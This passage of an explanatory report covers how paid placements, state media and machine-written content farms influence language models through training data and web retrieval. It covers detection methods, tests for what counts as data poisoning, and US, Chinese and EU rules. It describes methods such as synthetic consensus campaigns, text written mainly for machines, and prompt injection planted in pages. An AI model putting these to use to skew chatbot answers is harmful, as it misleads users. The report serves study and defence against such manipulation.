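Messing also ranked nine current models by how favourable they were to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable in both languages and used official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy" even in English. Training data may not be the main reason. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. This gives DeepSeek's developers a legal reason to shape its answers that OpenAI and Anthropic do not have.

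### Media control and bought placements

A government that controls its country's media can remove opposing texts, while a buyer of press releases can only add supporting ones. Suppose that a model's training data contains 100 texts that support a claim and 900 that oppose it. A model that only matched frequencies would give the claim a probability of 10%. If a censor removed 800 of the opposing texts, the probability would rise to 100 ÷ 200, or 50%. To get the same result, a buyer would have to publish 800 more supporting articles, and all of them would have to pass the developer's filters.

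China's government has also had years to publish, through thousands of outlets that must print what it sends them. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats key phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text and is used mainly in one country. Clock Tower X can repeat phrases, but it writes in English about one of the most heavily covered conflicts in the world. The Chinese results are therefore little help in predicting whether Clock Tower X's articles will affect a model through training. They are a better guide to what a government could do in a language with less text.

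Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million articles by state-funded or state-run outlets from FineWeb, a widely used open corpus. These outlets supplied 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. They supplied 0.2% in Chinese, but that figure counts pages on the outlets' own sites and excludes the copied wording that Waight and colleagues found elsewhere.

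In English, the share of state-media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. Multiplying these figures puts controlled outlets at about 0.14% of English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025. The recent jump in their share of state media came mostly from independent public broadcasters blocking crawlers. Li and colleagues also applied the 2025 classification to every year, so Voice of America counts as controlled throughout. With the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

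### State media in search results

Li and colleagues also tested retrieval with questions about which country a disputed territory belongs to. When a model retrieved articles from one country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claim. English-language articles, which governments write largely for foreign readers, had the strongest effect.

This is better evidence that answers changed than the citations of Pravda or Allyvia, because the researchers controlled what the model retrieved. But they also chose which articles the model could search, and a chatbot on the open web will usually find other accounts. Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposite positions on Crimea, so a model that retrieved both would have conflicting accounts to draw on.

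## How can paid influence be detected?

Waight and colleagues could find Chinese state media in a training corpus because they had more than 700,000 articles to compare with it. Someone looking for covert paid text usually has no such collection and does not know who the buyers are. Investigators have to combine evidence from the corpus, the model, the chatbot's live answers and the publisher, and only evidence from the publisher is likely to show that someone paid for the text.

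### Matching text in the corpus

To find copied text, researchers split each document into overlapping sequences of words and count how many sequences two documents share. Suppose a press release and an edited copy contain these sentences:

- Release: "The new sensor cuts energy use by a third in cold weather."
- Edited copy: "The new sensor cuts energy use by a third in cold climates."

Each sentence has 12 words and therefore eight five-word sequences. The two sentences share seven of these and contain nine different ones in total, so their similarity is 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78. A paraphrase such as "In winter, the device needs 33% less power" makes the same claim but shares no five-word sequence with the release, so its similarity is zero.

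Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus would take far too long. Developers instead use MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers. Each of many mathematical functions assigns a number to every sequence in the document, and the software keeps the lowest number from each function. The chance that two documents have the same lowest number equals their similarity. The corpus described in *FineWeb2* (2025) uses 14 groups of eight such numbers and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group. For two documents with similarity s, the chance of a match is

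P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The table applies this formula to a 400-word press release and one altered copy.

| Change in the copy | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 40 words added at the end | 0.91 | over 99.9% |
| 150 words added at the end | 0.73 | 67% |
| One word in ten replaced throughout | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| Complete paraphrase | 0 | 0% |

MinHash therefore catches most syndicated copies, but it misses a copy with 90% of its words unchanged if the changes are spread evenly. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) credits MinHash with catching lightly paraphrased text, while *DecomposeRL* (2026) warns that it misses paraphrased claims. These descriptions may differ because a light edit leaves many word sequences intact and a thorough rewording leaves almost none.

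Other software compares meaning by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for texts with similar content. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of coordinated posting on Telegram, uses embeddings that can match an English post with its Russian translation. But this method can also match articles by two journalists who independently reported the same event. In *ManufactuBERT* (2025), MinHash and a meaning-based filter together removed about 80% of a collection of web pages on manufacturing.

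Researchers can also lower the threshold for a match to find borrowed passages. Waight and colleagues set theirs at 0.2, on a related measure of shared five-word sequences, because a web page may copy a few paragraphs and surround them with other material. People who looked at the matched pairs generally suspected copying. But this method finds only copies of text the researchers already have.

Anyone who has a press release can trace it through the news with the index described in *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026), which covers 1.36 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive. The index keeps duplicate articles so that users can study syndication. A search for an unusual sentence takes less than a second and leads to the articles that contain it, with their sites and dates. Common Crawl finds articles through news feeds and sitemaps, so the archive probably misses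 many content farms.

### Machine-written sites

Articles on modern content farms are often originally worded, so text matching finds little. Investigators can instead look for signs that a language model wrote them. Detectors make too many mistakes on single pages, so *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) assesses whole websites.

One detection method takes 15 English pages from a site, each with at least 200 tokens of prose, and leaves out pages that mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site. Binoculars, an open-source detector, scores each page. A simple classifier uses the spread of the 15 scores to predict whether language models wrote most of the site.

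He and Govindan tested this on websites archived in 2014, before modern language models, and on copies of such sites in which a language model had replaced the main text. In nine out of ten trials, the software mislabelled no more than 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the machine-written ones. For sites made with two commercial website builders, it missed up to 2.6%. With only one page per site, the share of missed machine-written sites rose to 15.2%.

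Machine-written sites made up 20.9% of the sites that first appeared in the Common Crawl sample in 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. They made up 13.6% of the sites in Bing's results for how-to questions in 2025. The Common Crawl figures cover only sites with at least 15 suitable English pages, about 9% of the sites sampled, so they do not describe the web as a whole.

The true share is probably higher, because the software misses text from the newest models. It identified none of the 67 sites that He and Govindan made with Wix's updated website builder in September 2026, and it also missed sites written by GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. With Pangram's commercial detector, the software identified all the new Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

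Machine-written text is also weak evidence of payment. Many of the sites belonged to plumbers, clinics and other businesses describing their own services, and a detector would miss a sponsored article written by a human freelancer. The method can help investigators choose which sites to examine, but it cannot identify which articles were paid for.

### Memorisation probes

Memorisation probes work best on base models, which continue whatever text they receive. An assistant may answer, summarise or refuse instead. The commercial models that Waight and colleagues tested refused, on average, to complete 63 of the 1,000 state-media phrases.

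A model can complete a passage correctly without having memorised it, because some text is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. Given passages from Wikipedia entries in that data, the model exactly reproduced the next ten tokens 7.5% of the time. For similar passages it had never seen, the rate was 1.8%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was guessing.

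A probe needs control texts for this reason. They should match the suspect text in source, format and length, but the model must not have trained on them. For a press release, good controls would be releases that the same company issued after the model's training data ends. Researchers calculate how probable the model finds the correct continuation of each text, then rank the suspect text among the controls:

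p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

If the release scores higher than all 99 controls, p is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. A release the model had never seen would score this high only about 1% of the time. With only nine controls, p cannot fall below 10%, however well the model completes the release.

Researchers can interpret the same number as evidence of an effect or of no effect if they lack suitable controls. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study in which a model reproduced 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*. The researchers treated that figure as close to zero in a comparison test, although a similar figure in the main experiment would have counted as memorisation of nearly a fifth of the book.

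Waight and colleagues compared state-media phrases with common phrases from the Chinese web, but the models had probably seen both in training, so the comparison does not measure guessing. The researchers addressed guessing separately by estimating that the state-media phrases were less predictable. DFRLab reports no matched controls for CGTN's press release, but guessing is an unlikely explanation for an almost word-for-word copy of such a specific text.

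A failed probe does not show that a model never trained on the text, because even a memorised text may not appear if the prompt does not bring it out. Researchers in this field usually accept missed cases in return for fewer false positives, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. A model could also learn a claim from a campaign of many differently worded articles without memorising any one of them. The campaigns most likely to change answers may therefore be the hardest to find with a probe.

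Detection can also depend on access to a model's probabilities. For some books, Cooper and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised passages to which it gave a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷. The model would practically never produce such a passage, so only someone who can read its probabilities can see the evidence. Companies that offer only a chat window do not provide these probabilities.

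### Tracing an answer to training text

Tracing tools work backward from a model's answer to its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps the most distinctive ones. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. It can search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

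A match shows where a model could have learned some wording, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer. If a passage appears in more than ten documents, the tool picks ten at random, so for a widely syndicated release it might show a television station's copy and leave out the wire's original.

Rewording can defeat a search for exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets, but in longer ones each new name broke the exact match, and the true source no longer ranked first. A model that paraphrases a press release from its training data would cause the same problem.

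The tool also needs the complete training data, which most leading developers keep private. Outsiders can search Common Crawl or an open corpus instead, but they cannot know which pages a developer kept for training. Developers could run such a tool on their own data, as could a regulator or outside auditor with access.

### Changes in live answers

Anyone can test a chatbot for paid influence, even if its training data is secret. The clearest method uses planted markers, like those in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Before publishing their articles, the researchers searched the web for each invented subject and asked ten AI search services about it, requiring that none give a substantive answer. They then asked the same questions at about the same time each day, with the chatbot's memory turned off where possible. Two people checked answers that might have paraphrased a marker.

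An invented statistic or a new product name in a paid campaign can serve as a marker for investigators, who can't plant their own in someone else's campaign. If a chatbot repeats such a detail, the campaign is the likely source, although the detail may have reached the chatbot through another page that copied it.

Before-and-after comparisons require answers collected before the campaign and many repetitions of each question, because a chatbot's answers vary. If a chatbot recommended a brand in two of ten answers before a campaign and four of ten afterwards, chance could easily explain the difference, but it would be very unlikely to explain a rise from 20 of 100 answers to 40 of 100. Asking about a rival that ran no campaign also helps. If the chatbot recommends both brands more often, a change to the chatbot is a more likely cause than the campaign.

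For political subjects, researchers can compare a chatbot's answers in different languages, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese and English. The judges did not know which language each answer had come from. An article on Good Authority, a political science website, reports a later comparison with GPT-5.5. The method is suited to detecting the influence of a government that dominates the text in one language, but it would reveal little about a press release that circulates only in English. A developer could also remove the difference between languages by translating every question into English first, but Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the influence without removing it.

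Monitoring which sites chatbots cite can reveal an unsuspected campaign, for example when an obscure site suddenly becomes a common source. Each service needs separate monitoring because different services cite different sites. In Liu and colleagues' data, two services' lists of their 20 most-cited sites overlapped by only about 20% on average. Monitoring citations misses text that a chatbot uses without linking to it.

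### The publisher and the payer

No test of the text alone can reveal who paid for it. A company can post an announcement in its own newsroom and also pay a wire to distribute the same words. Software that processes only those words cannot distinguish the paid copy from the unpaid one. A "sponsored" label would distinguish them, but a publisher can leave it off and extraction software can remove it. Liu and colleagues conclude that nobody should call a page paid without evidence from outside the page.

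Advertising accounts can provide evidence of who owns a site. Websites with the same Google AdSense account number send their advertising revenue to the same recipient. A study by He and Govindan found 18 machine-written sites that shared one AdSense number and had more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site attributed all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

Another 32 sites looked identical and ran the same distinctive code. They carried no advertisements, but all linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose members pay for links to improve their search rankings. This is unusually good evidence of payment because selling links would explain why the sites existed. A shared hosting company or WordPress theme is much weaker evidence, since thousands of unrelated sites may use the same one.

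Several weak signs can add up to a strong case. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 sites that impersonated other publications for Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. Some articles contained text accidentally left by a language model, and the collection as a whole was highly repetitive. A third test had language models rewrite the articles and measured how much they changed, because models tend to change machine-written text less than human writing. All three tests indicated an automated production system, but the rewriting test took an average of 95.5 hours of graphics-processor time per model.

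Timing can reveal coordination. *TeleTwin* looks for channels that post the same text or link within an hour, or that are active in the same two-minute periods more often than expected. Such a test would flag every press-release wire if applied to news sites, because partner sites republish the same text within minutes as part of the service. Sudden changes in an account's subject, like those behind Liu and colleagues' $14 purchase, may be more informative.

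Direct proof of payment comes from contracts, invoices, leaks, official filings or a purchase by the investigators themselves, though a purchase proves payment only for the articles they ordered. Filings under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act revealed Clock Tower X's client, its fees and its plan to influence chatbots. An analysis of its articles could not have established any of these. But the law depends on firms registering, and it covers only work for foreign interests, so it doesn't require a domestic company that buys guest posts to file anything.

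### False alarms

Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if covert placements are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a million documents are covert placements, and that a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 covert placements and 9,990 other documents.

| Illustrative numbers | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Covert placements | 1,000 | 950 |
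| Other documents | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, about 9%, are correct. A developer who deleted every flagged document would lose about ten ordinary documents for each placement removed. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

Adding a different kind of evidence is often easier. Suppose investigators also check who owns each flagged site, and this confirms 80% of the real placements and 2% of the false alarms. That would leave 760 real placements and about 200 false alarms, so 79% of the remaining flags would be correct. This calculation assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true if both tend to flag small, new websites.

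Error rates on a related task suggest that most of a detector's flags would be wrong if the pages it looks for are rare. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether each supported a given pro-Kremlin narrative. About 18% did. GPT-5.4 found 69% of these pages, and 73% of its flags were correct. If only one page in a thousand supported the narrative, the same error rates would make about 1% of its flags correct. Smaller models often flagged pages merely for discussing the subject. People also found the task difficult, and their agreement with one another was only moderate.

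### Defences and their costs

Developers can filter paid text before training or limit its use when a chatbot searches the web. Liu and colleagues suggest several defences for web search, such as limiting how much an answer relies on any one site, but did not test them. They note that such a limit could harm answers on narrow subjects that depend on a few specialist sites.

Domain blocklists are quick and easy to apply. Tonneau and colleagues tested a list of known Russian propaganda sites on their search results. The list caught 35% of the pages that supported a narrative, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative in question. Most of the pages it missed were on mainstream news sites, government sites and other domains that no such list would include. Press releases pose the same problem. Blocking PR Newswire would leave the copies on Yahoo and local television sites,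 and blocking those sites would also remove their journalism.

Provenance-aware filtering takes account of where a text came from and who issued it. Developers already have some of the tools for this. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* chooses between near-identical documents using their quality and a ranking of sources. A developer could use such a ranking to keep the wire's copy of a press release, which names the issuer, instead of a news site's copy that may look like reporting. But somebody has to build and maintain the ranking, and ranking unknown sources low would also penalise honest new publishers.

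Comparing successive crawls can reveal sites that suddenly grow or change character. A study by He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites that had pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14% of them, the later pages scored as clearly more machine-like, about 14 times as many sites as chance would produce. CGS.org, for example, had belonged to a non-profit research centre and later hosted generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. This method is slow, and suspicious pages may already be in a training corpus by the time of the next crawl. A change in the crawler's priorities can also look like growth, which may account for some of the increase in Pravda's archived pages.

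Giving less weight to syndicated copies would remove much of the advantage of paying for wide distribution. Some developers instead give more weight to text that has been widely copied. *FineWeb2* keeps one copy from each group of duplicates, records how many there were, and uses that number to set how often the text is repeated in training. This improved the resulting models, probably because people tend to copy useful pages, but it could also give a press release more weight for being on hundreds of sites. Down-weighting copies would also reduce the influence of news agency reports and public health advice, which are widely republished too, and would do little about articles that make the same claim in different words.

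A chatbot could also warn users when an answer depends on very few independent sources. This would help most in data voids, where paid text has the most influence. The chatbot would have to count all copies of a press release as one source. The warning would also appear on many accurate answers, because a small company's website is often the only source on its products. Users may learn to ignore a warning they see too often. A buyer could avoid triggering it by paying for several differently worded pages on separate sites. A similar arrangement most often influenced the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

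## Where does legitimate publication end and data poisoning begin?

Before developers can filter out poisoned text, they have to decide what counts as poisoned, and they can't decide that from the act of publishing alone. If a pump manufacturer pays PR Newswire to distribute an announcement and a model later learns from it, few people would object. CGTN's documentary release went out on the same wire and would take the same route into a model, but DFRLab reported the result in an audit of influence operations.

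People also disagree about individual campaigns. Brad Parscale calls Clock Tower X's work for Israel ethical. Craig Holman of the campaign group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that Israel's efforts are "anything but normal lobbying activity" and that he had never heard of another lobby manipulating search results.

Whether a text counts as data poisoning depends on whose interests it harms, but people disagree about that, and outsiders can rarely tell what a publisher intended. Outsiders therefore look for other signs, six of which are common.

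### Six possible tests

The simplest test is whether the text is false. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation of the GEO trade, Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who now works in legal communications, calls this the only standard and adds that false praise can be as unlawful as false criticism. The test works well for the Apollo-9 wristband, which did not exist, but badly when every statement is true and the selection misleads. *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026), by Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, who study competition law at Nankai University, gives the example of a company that pays a vendor to post carefully selected claims on many platforms until chatbots recommend it. Chen and Zhu regard this as one of the hard cases for Chinese law, since none of the posts is plainly false.

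Hidden sponsorship matters because readers who know who paid for a text can discount it. The earnings service described by Caixin Global fails a disclosure test, since investors are not told that the company helped plan the articles behind an answer. The Clock Tower X sites pass because they all carry a notice naming Israel's government, even though people who read a chatbot's answer may never see that notice.

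One test of legitimacy is whether a text's authors and reviewers are real, since invented ones give it credibility it has not earned. The Apollo-9's "expert" reviews rightly fail this test, but so does a novel published under a pen name, and scripted news in a real Chinese newspaper passes. The test is also a poor guide to a text's effect on a trained model, because invented experts worked about as well as real ones in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

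Some campaigns use volume to fake independent agreement. Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, calls this "synthetic consensus", in which many sources seem to agree but all copy one origin. Each article may look like ordinary promotion, and the pattern is visible only across the whole batch. The Apollo-9 campaign fits this description well. However, a test that only counted copies would also classify public health advice as poisoning. Chen Bing and Zhu argue that frequent repetition alone does not make promotion unlawful. A better test would be whether the publisher hid the common origin.

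Another test is whether a text is meant mainly for machines, as in LLM grooming. It identifies the Clock Tower X sites, which few people visit. But it would wrongly classify a software manual as poisoning if the company rewrote it so that coding assistants make fewer mistakes. It also misses Chinese state media, which are written for people, even though the evidence of an effect on models is strongest for them.

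Breaking a host site's rules is the easiest sign of data poisoning to check. Automated comments on other people's pages, like those Graf and colleagues simulated, would usually break them. But the release that called *Get Found* "bestselling" passed the wire's checks, and a publisher who owns the site can write its rules. Checking for broken rules can also flag honest people, such as a shop owner who corrects a false claim in a forum that bans self-promotion.

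### The tests applied to six cases

The table applies each test to six cases. "Probably" marks an inference.

| Case | False claims | Hidden sponsor | Invented authors | Faked agreement | Written for machines | Breaks a host's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate company release | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| CGTN release | None shown | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
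| Apollo-9 reviews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Clock Tower X sites | Disputed | Not on the sites | None shown | Probably in part | Yes | Uses its own sites |
| Hyperstition novels | Fiction | No | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Domestic state media (China) | Probably some | Probably in part | Probably few | Probably | No | Probably not |

The accurate company release and the Apollo-9 reviews are the easy cases. CGTN's release looks much like the company's, so anyone who objects to it is probably objecting to the issuer. That can be reasonable, but it is a judgement about a government rather than a method of publishing.

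Hyperstition and Clock Tower X both openly write for models, but their text reaches developers in different ways. Silverbook released the novels as a dataset that a developer has to choose, while crawlers collect the Clock Tower X sites along with everything else. The sites also look independent of one another, so a model could treat them as several sources, though it's untested whether any model does.

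State media are the hardest case to classify. Each outlet is known, but readers may not realize that many newspapers printed the same government script. Such text changed a model's answers in Waight and colleagues' experiment, yet it does not clearly fail most of the tests. The tests mainly measure a publisher's honesty, which may have little to do with how much the text changes a model.

They also leave out the developer's consent. Anthropic trained Claude on synthetic stories about admirable AI, much as Silverbook hoped others would do with the Hyperstition novels. People would not normally call that poisoning, because the developer chose the text. But the developer's consent does not protect users, since a developer could knowingly train a model on misleading material.

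No single test sorts all six cases correctly. Chen Bing and Zhu combine several tests, asking whether the content is true, whether the method of spreading it is proper, whether people can recognise it as promotion, and whether it misleads consumers or harms competition. This works fairly well for commercial cases but is less useful for politics, where people often disagree about what is misleading.

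### The dispute over the word "poisoning"

GEO practitioners in China distinguish "white hats" from "black hats", terms they borrowed from search optimisation. According to *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* (Song Herun and Wang Jinling, 2026), which drew on interviews with nine vendors, white hats improve and better organise a client's real content, while black hats flood small sites and social accounts with cheap articles, fake experts and made-up rankings.

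In April 2026, a think tank at the newspaper National Business Daily and more than 40 other organisations published an initiative for "responsible GEO". A handbook followed in June. Fan Qianqian (2026) reports in *影响AI答案的红线在哪？* that the handbook covers nine kinds of risk and separates conduct that calls for caution from conduct that is forbidden.

The distinction is useful, but people in the industry helped draw it and have an interest in their own work counting as legitimate. Vendors can also change their language without changing what they sell. Beijing Youth Daily found that some had stopped advertising influence over models' answers and now offered "source management" or more accurate recognition of a client's brand.

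Others use "poisoning" much more broadly. Graf and colleagues put the word in the title of their paper on propaganda in web comments. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard wrote that state-backed outlets often aim at "infecting the AI models with false claims" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*). One argument for this usage is that propaganda and hidden triggers both exploit the fact that developers train on text from strangers.

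China's Ministry of State Security also counts mass-produced false GEO content as data poisoning. Its April 2026 notice, republished in Huanqiu's *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!*, calls the practice a danger to national security.

Lian objects to putting all these practices "in the same basket" and wants to separate effects on training from effects on retrieval. Lian compares the effects on retrieval to giving the model a room of doctored reference material.

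The word "poisoning" also has political uses. China Media Project notes that Chinese officials have long described unwelcome information as contamination that the state must clean up. In December 2025, the Ministry of State Security warned about models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives". On that view, accurate foreign reporting could count as poison. China Media Project argues that the state's own control over Chinese models is the more insidious manipulation.

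After the March broadcast, CGTN (2026), which itself buys press releases, also warned about GEO. It reported that companies could pay to turn misleading advertisements into seemingly authoritative "standard answers".

Waight and colleagues prefer the term "institutional influence". According to Hendrix, they suspect that the pattern they found is a by-product of how companies train models, not of a direct effort to manipulate them. The term suits their evidence because it requires no proof of intent. But it gives developers little help in deciding what to remove, because every large publisher, including Wikipedia, has some influence. The researchers also worry that governments could start to influence models this way deliberately, in which case "poisoning" might also fit.

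Another position is that writing for AI readers is ordinary speech. Publishers have written for search engines for decades. Developers choose what to train on, and nobody has a duty to keep opinions off the web for their convenience. Parscale uses similar reasoning to defend Clock Tower X, and Hyperstition relies on it too. The title of Silverbook's funding proposal promised to "nudge future AI training data nicer".

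This position is most convincing when writers are open about their purpose and developers can easily exclude their work. It is much weaker for the Apollo-9 reviews, because the freedom to praise a product does not normally include the freedom to pose as eight independent experts.

The word "poisoning" is probably most useful for text whose publisher hides something that developers or readers need in order to judge it. The Apollo-9 reviews would count, but the Hyperstition novels would not. The Clock Tower X sites might count, depending partly on whether their disclosure reaches the person who reads the chatbot's answer.

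### How a sponsorship label gets lost

Suppose a news site publishes a paid article about a pump, with "Sponsored content" above the headline and "Paid for by Acme Pumps" at the foot of the page. Someone who reads a language model's answer based on the article may see neither label.

| Stage | What may remain |
|---|---|
| Page in a browser | The article and both labels |
| Text extraction | The article, because the software may discard the labels as boilerplate |
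| Line filters like those used for C4 | The article without either label, since neither ends in a punctuation mark |
| Search snippet of about 25 words | The sentences that best match the query |
| Chatbot's answer | The claim in new words, perhaps with a link to the news site |

This sequence is an inference from how the software works. It shows how a label can disappear, not how often one does.

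Some labels exist only in a page's code. Google asks site owners to mark paid links as "sponsored" or "nofollow" in the HTML. A search engine can read the mark, but extraction software that keeps only plain text will drop it. The mark also applies only to a link, so it does not show that anyone paid for the whole article.

Clock Tower X's notices are at the foot of its pages, where extraction software often looks for boilerplate to remove. They may therefore be lost more easily than the attribution in a press release, which usually names the company in its first sentence. A summary can still drop that attribution. It can shorten "Acme Pumps announced that its new model uses a third less energy" to "the new model uses a third less energy", which presents the company's claim as fact.

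Waight and colleagues, quoted by Hendrix, warn that a model's answer "severs information and opinion from their source". Search pages at least show advertisements separately, but a chatbot may combine a paid claim and a journalist's finding in one sentence. Even a user who checks the links may not be able to tell which came from which source.

### Rules in the United States

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), under which Clock Tower X registered, also requires labels. According to the US Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, agents of foreign clients must conspicuously label the "informational materials" they distribute in the United States, unless an exemption applies. The label is meant to let the public judge the material with the foreign interest in mind.

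The labeling rules under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) fit websites awkwardly. FindLaw's *Labeling informational materials* reproduces the current regulation, which specifically requires foreign agents to insert the labeling statement at the beginning of a film. In January 2025, the Justice Department proposed new rules that would also define "informational materials" for the first time, according to FARA.us' *DOJ Finally Publishes Proposed Revisions to FARA Regulations*.

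Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that in August the Justice Department was considering a final rule that would adopt many of the proposed revisions and clarify how to label digital media. The department gave no date for publishing the rule.

Enforcement has been uneven. Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement* describes a February 2025 memorandum that limited criminal investigations to matters resembling espionage. But in May 2026, prosecutors won a conviction of former congressman David Rivera over a secret lobbying campaign.

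FARA doesn't cover purely domestic campaigns, and it requires only the foreign client's agent to label the material. A chatbot company that summarises a Clock Tower X article for its own users is probably not acting as Israel's agent, so the law would not require the company to label the chatbot's answer.

The Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides call for clear disclosure of any payment or other connection that readers would not expect and that could affect how much they trust a commercial endorsement. The Guides explain how the commission applies the general law against deceptive advertising. A separate rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake consumer reviews, including AI-written ones attributed to people who do not exist, and allows fines for knowing violations.

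An American company that copied the Apollo-9 campaign would probably break both the rule and the general law. But both are aimed at commerce, so they would not apply to a campaign about foreign policy. They also do not require a chatbot to repeat a disclosure that was on the original page.

### China's response after March 2026

China has mostly relied on existing laws and temporary campaigns. *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, from the advertising lawyers' network GALA, lists laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights that already prohibit false claims. These laws apply to advertisers that order generative engine optimization (GEO) services and can also apply to vendors and platforms.

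Legal scholars disagree about how well these laws fit. Zhao Binghao, a professor quoted by Caixin Global, says they don't settle what counts as GEO abuse or who is responsible for it. Chen Bing and Zhu think the main difficulty is applying the laws. A company that invents a ranking can be guilty of false advertising even if no chatbot ever repeats it. But to prove that someone technically disrupted a chatbot's operation, a regulator would need stronger evidence, such as repeated tests over time and records of what the vendor posted, rather than one bad answer.

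Responsibility would depend on what each party knew and controlled. A client that ordered a fake ranking would usually bear the main responsibility, and a vendor that knowingly produced it could also be liable. A chatbot company would not be responsible for every false page its chatbot cited, but it could not avoid all responsibility by calling its technology neutral.

On 20 April 2026, the market regulator announced a six-month campaign on internet advertising. Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued notice on key tasks* (2026) reports that the campaign covered platforms, advertisers, publishers and endorsers. Platforms had to label AI-generated advertisements, and the priorities included advertising through networks of rented accounts, which resembles how GEO vendors publish.

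Ten days later, the internet regulator began a four-month campaign against AI misuse, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The notice, translated in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists malicious GEO marketing under data poisoning, along with tampering with training data and forging authoritative sources. It also covers people who sell tools or tutorials for poisoning, and it faults AI services that do not cross-check their sources or mark links to them, so chatbot companies bear part of the burden.

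Both campaigns were due to finish by late October. In June, while they were still under way, Beijing Youth Daily found that the trade had continued and that publicity had made more people aware of it.

Securities Times' *GEO服务告别“无标可依” 行业首份团体标准公布* reports that an advertising association published five voluntary industry standards in September 2026, with 41 organisations taking part. The standards bar forged endorsements, hidden text, keyword stuffing and prompt injection (planting instructions for a model in a page). They also require human review of all GEO content in fields such as finance and medicine. A vendor can ignore the standards unless a client writes them into a contract.

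None of these measures deals clearly with true but selective promotion, and some proposals would strengthen state media. Beijing Youth Daily reports that journalists and academics want the government to issue a whitelist of sources for models to rely on, with mainstream media at the top. An advertising official told the paper that DeepSeek already treats government sites and central media as core sources. A whitelist would make cheap posts less effective, but vendors also buy space on news sites because they believe models give more weight to them. Buying influence might therefore become more expensive but still be possible.

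### EU rules on political advertising

The EU's rules on political advertising, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), have applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), political advertising includes paid messages from political actors, and messages designed to influence votes or the making of laws and regulations. The rules bind sponsors, agencies and publishers whenever an advertisement reaches people in the EU, even if the sponsor is elsewhere. A recital in the Council of the EU's text mentions public relations firms and publishing content for payment. A trade association's paid release about a pending law could therefore count as political advertising, depending on its purpose.

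Publishers of political advertisements in the EU must name the sponsor and provide a notice with details such as the amount paid. Sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for these advertisements in the three months before an election or referendum, according to the European Commission's *New EU rules on political advertising come into effect* (2025).

The EU's rules on political advertising come closer than the others to addressing lost labels. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1410* (2025) restates that a label must stay in place when someone redistributes the advertisement, and that an online notice must be machine-readable. Software could use such a notice to recognise a paid political article before adding it to a corpus.

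But the duties fall on those who prepare or publish advertisements, and the rules do not clearly require a model developer to read the notice. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's paraphrase counts as further distribution. The rules exclude editorial content and views people express in a personal capacity, so they would not cover much of what state media publish. They do not cover ordinary product promotion either.

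### Google's spam policies

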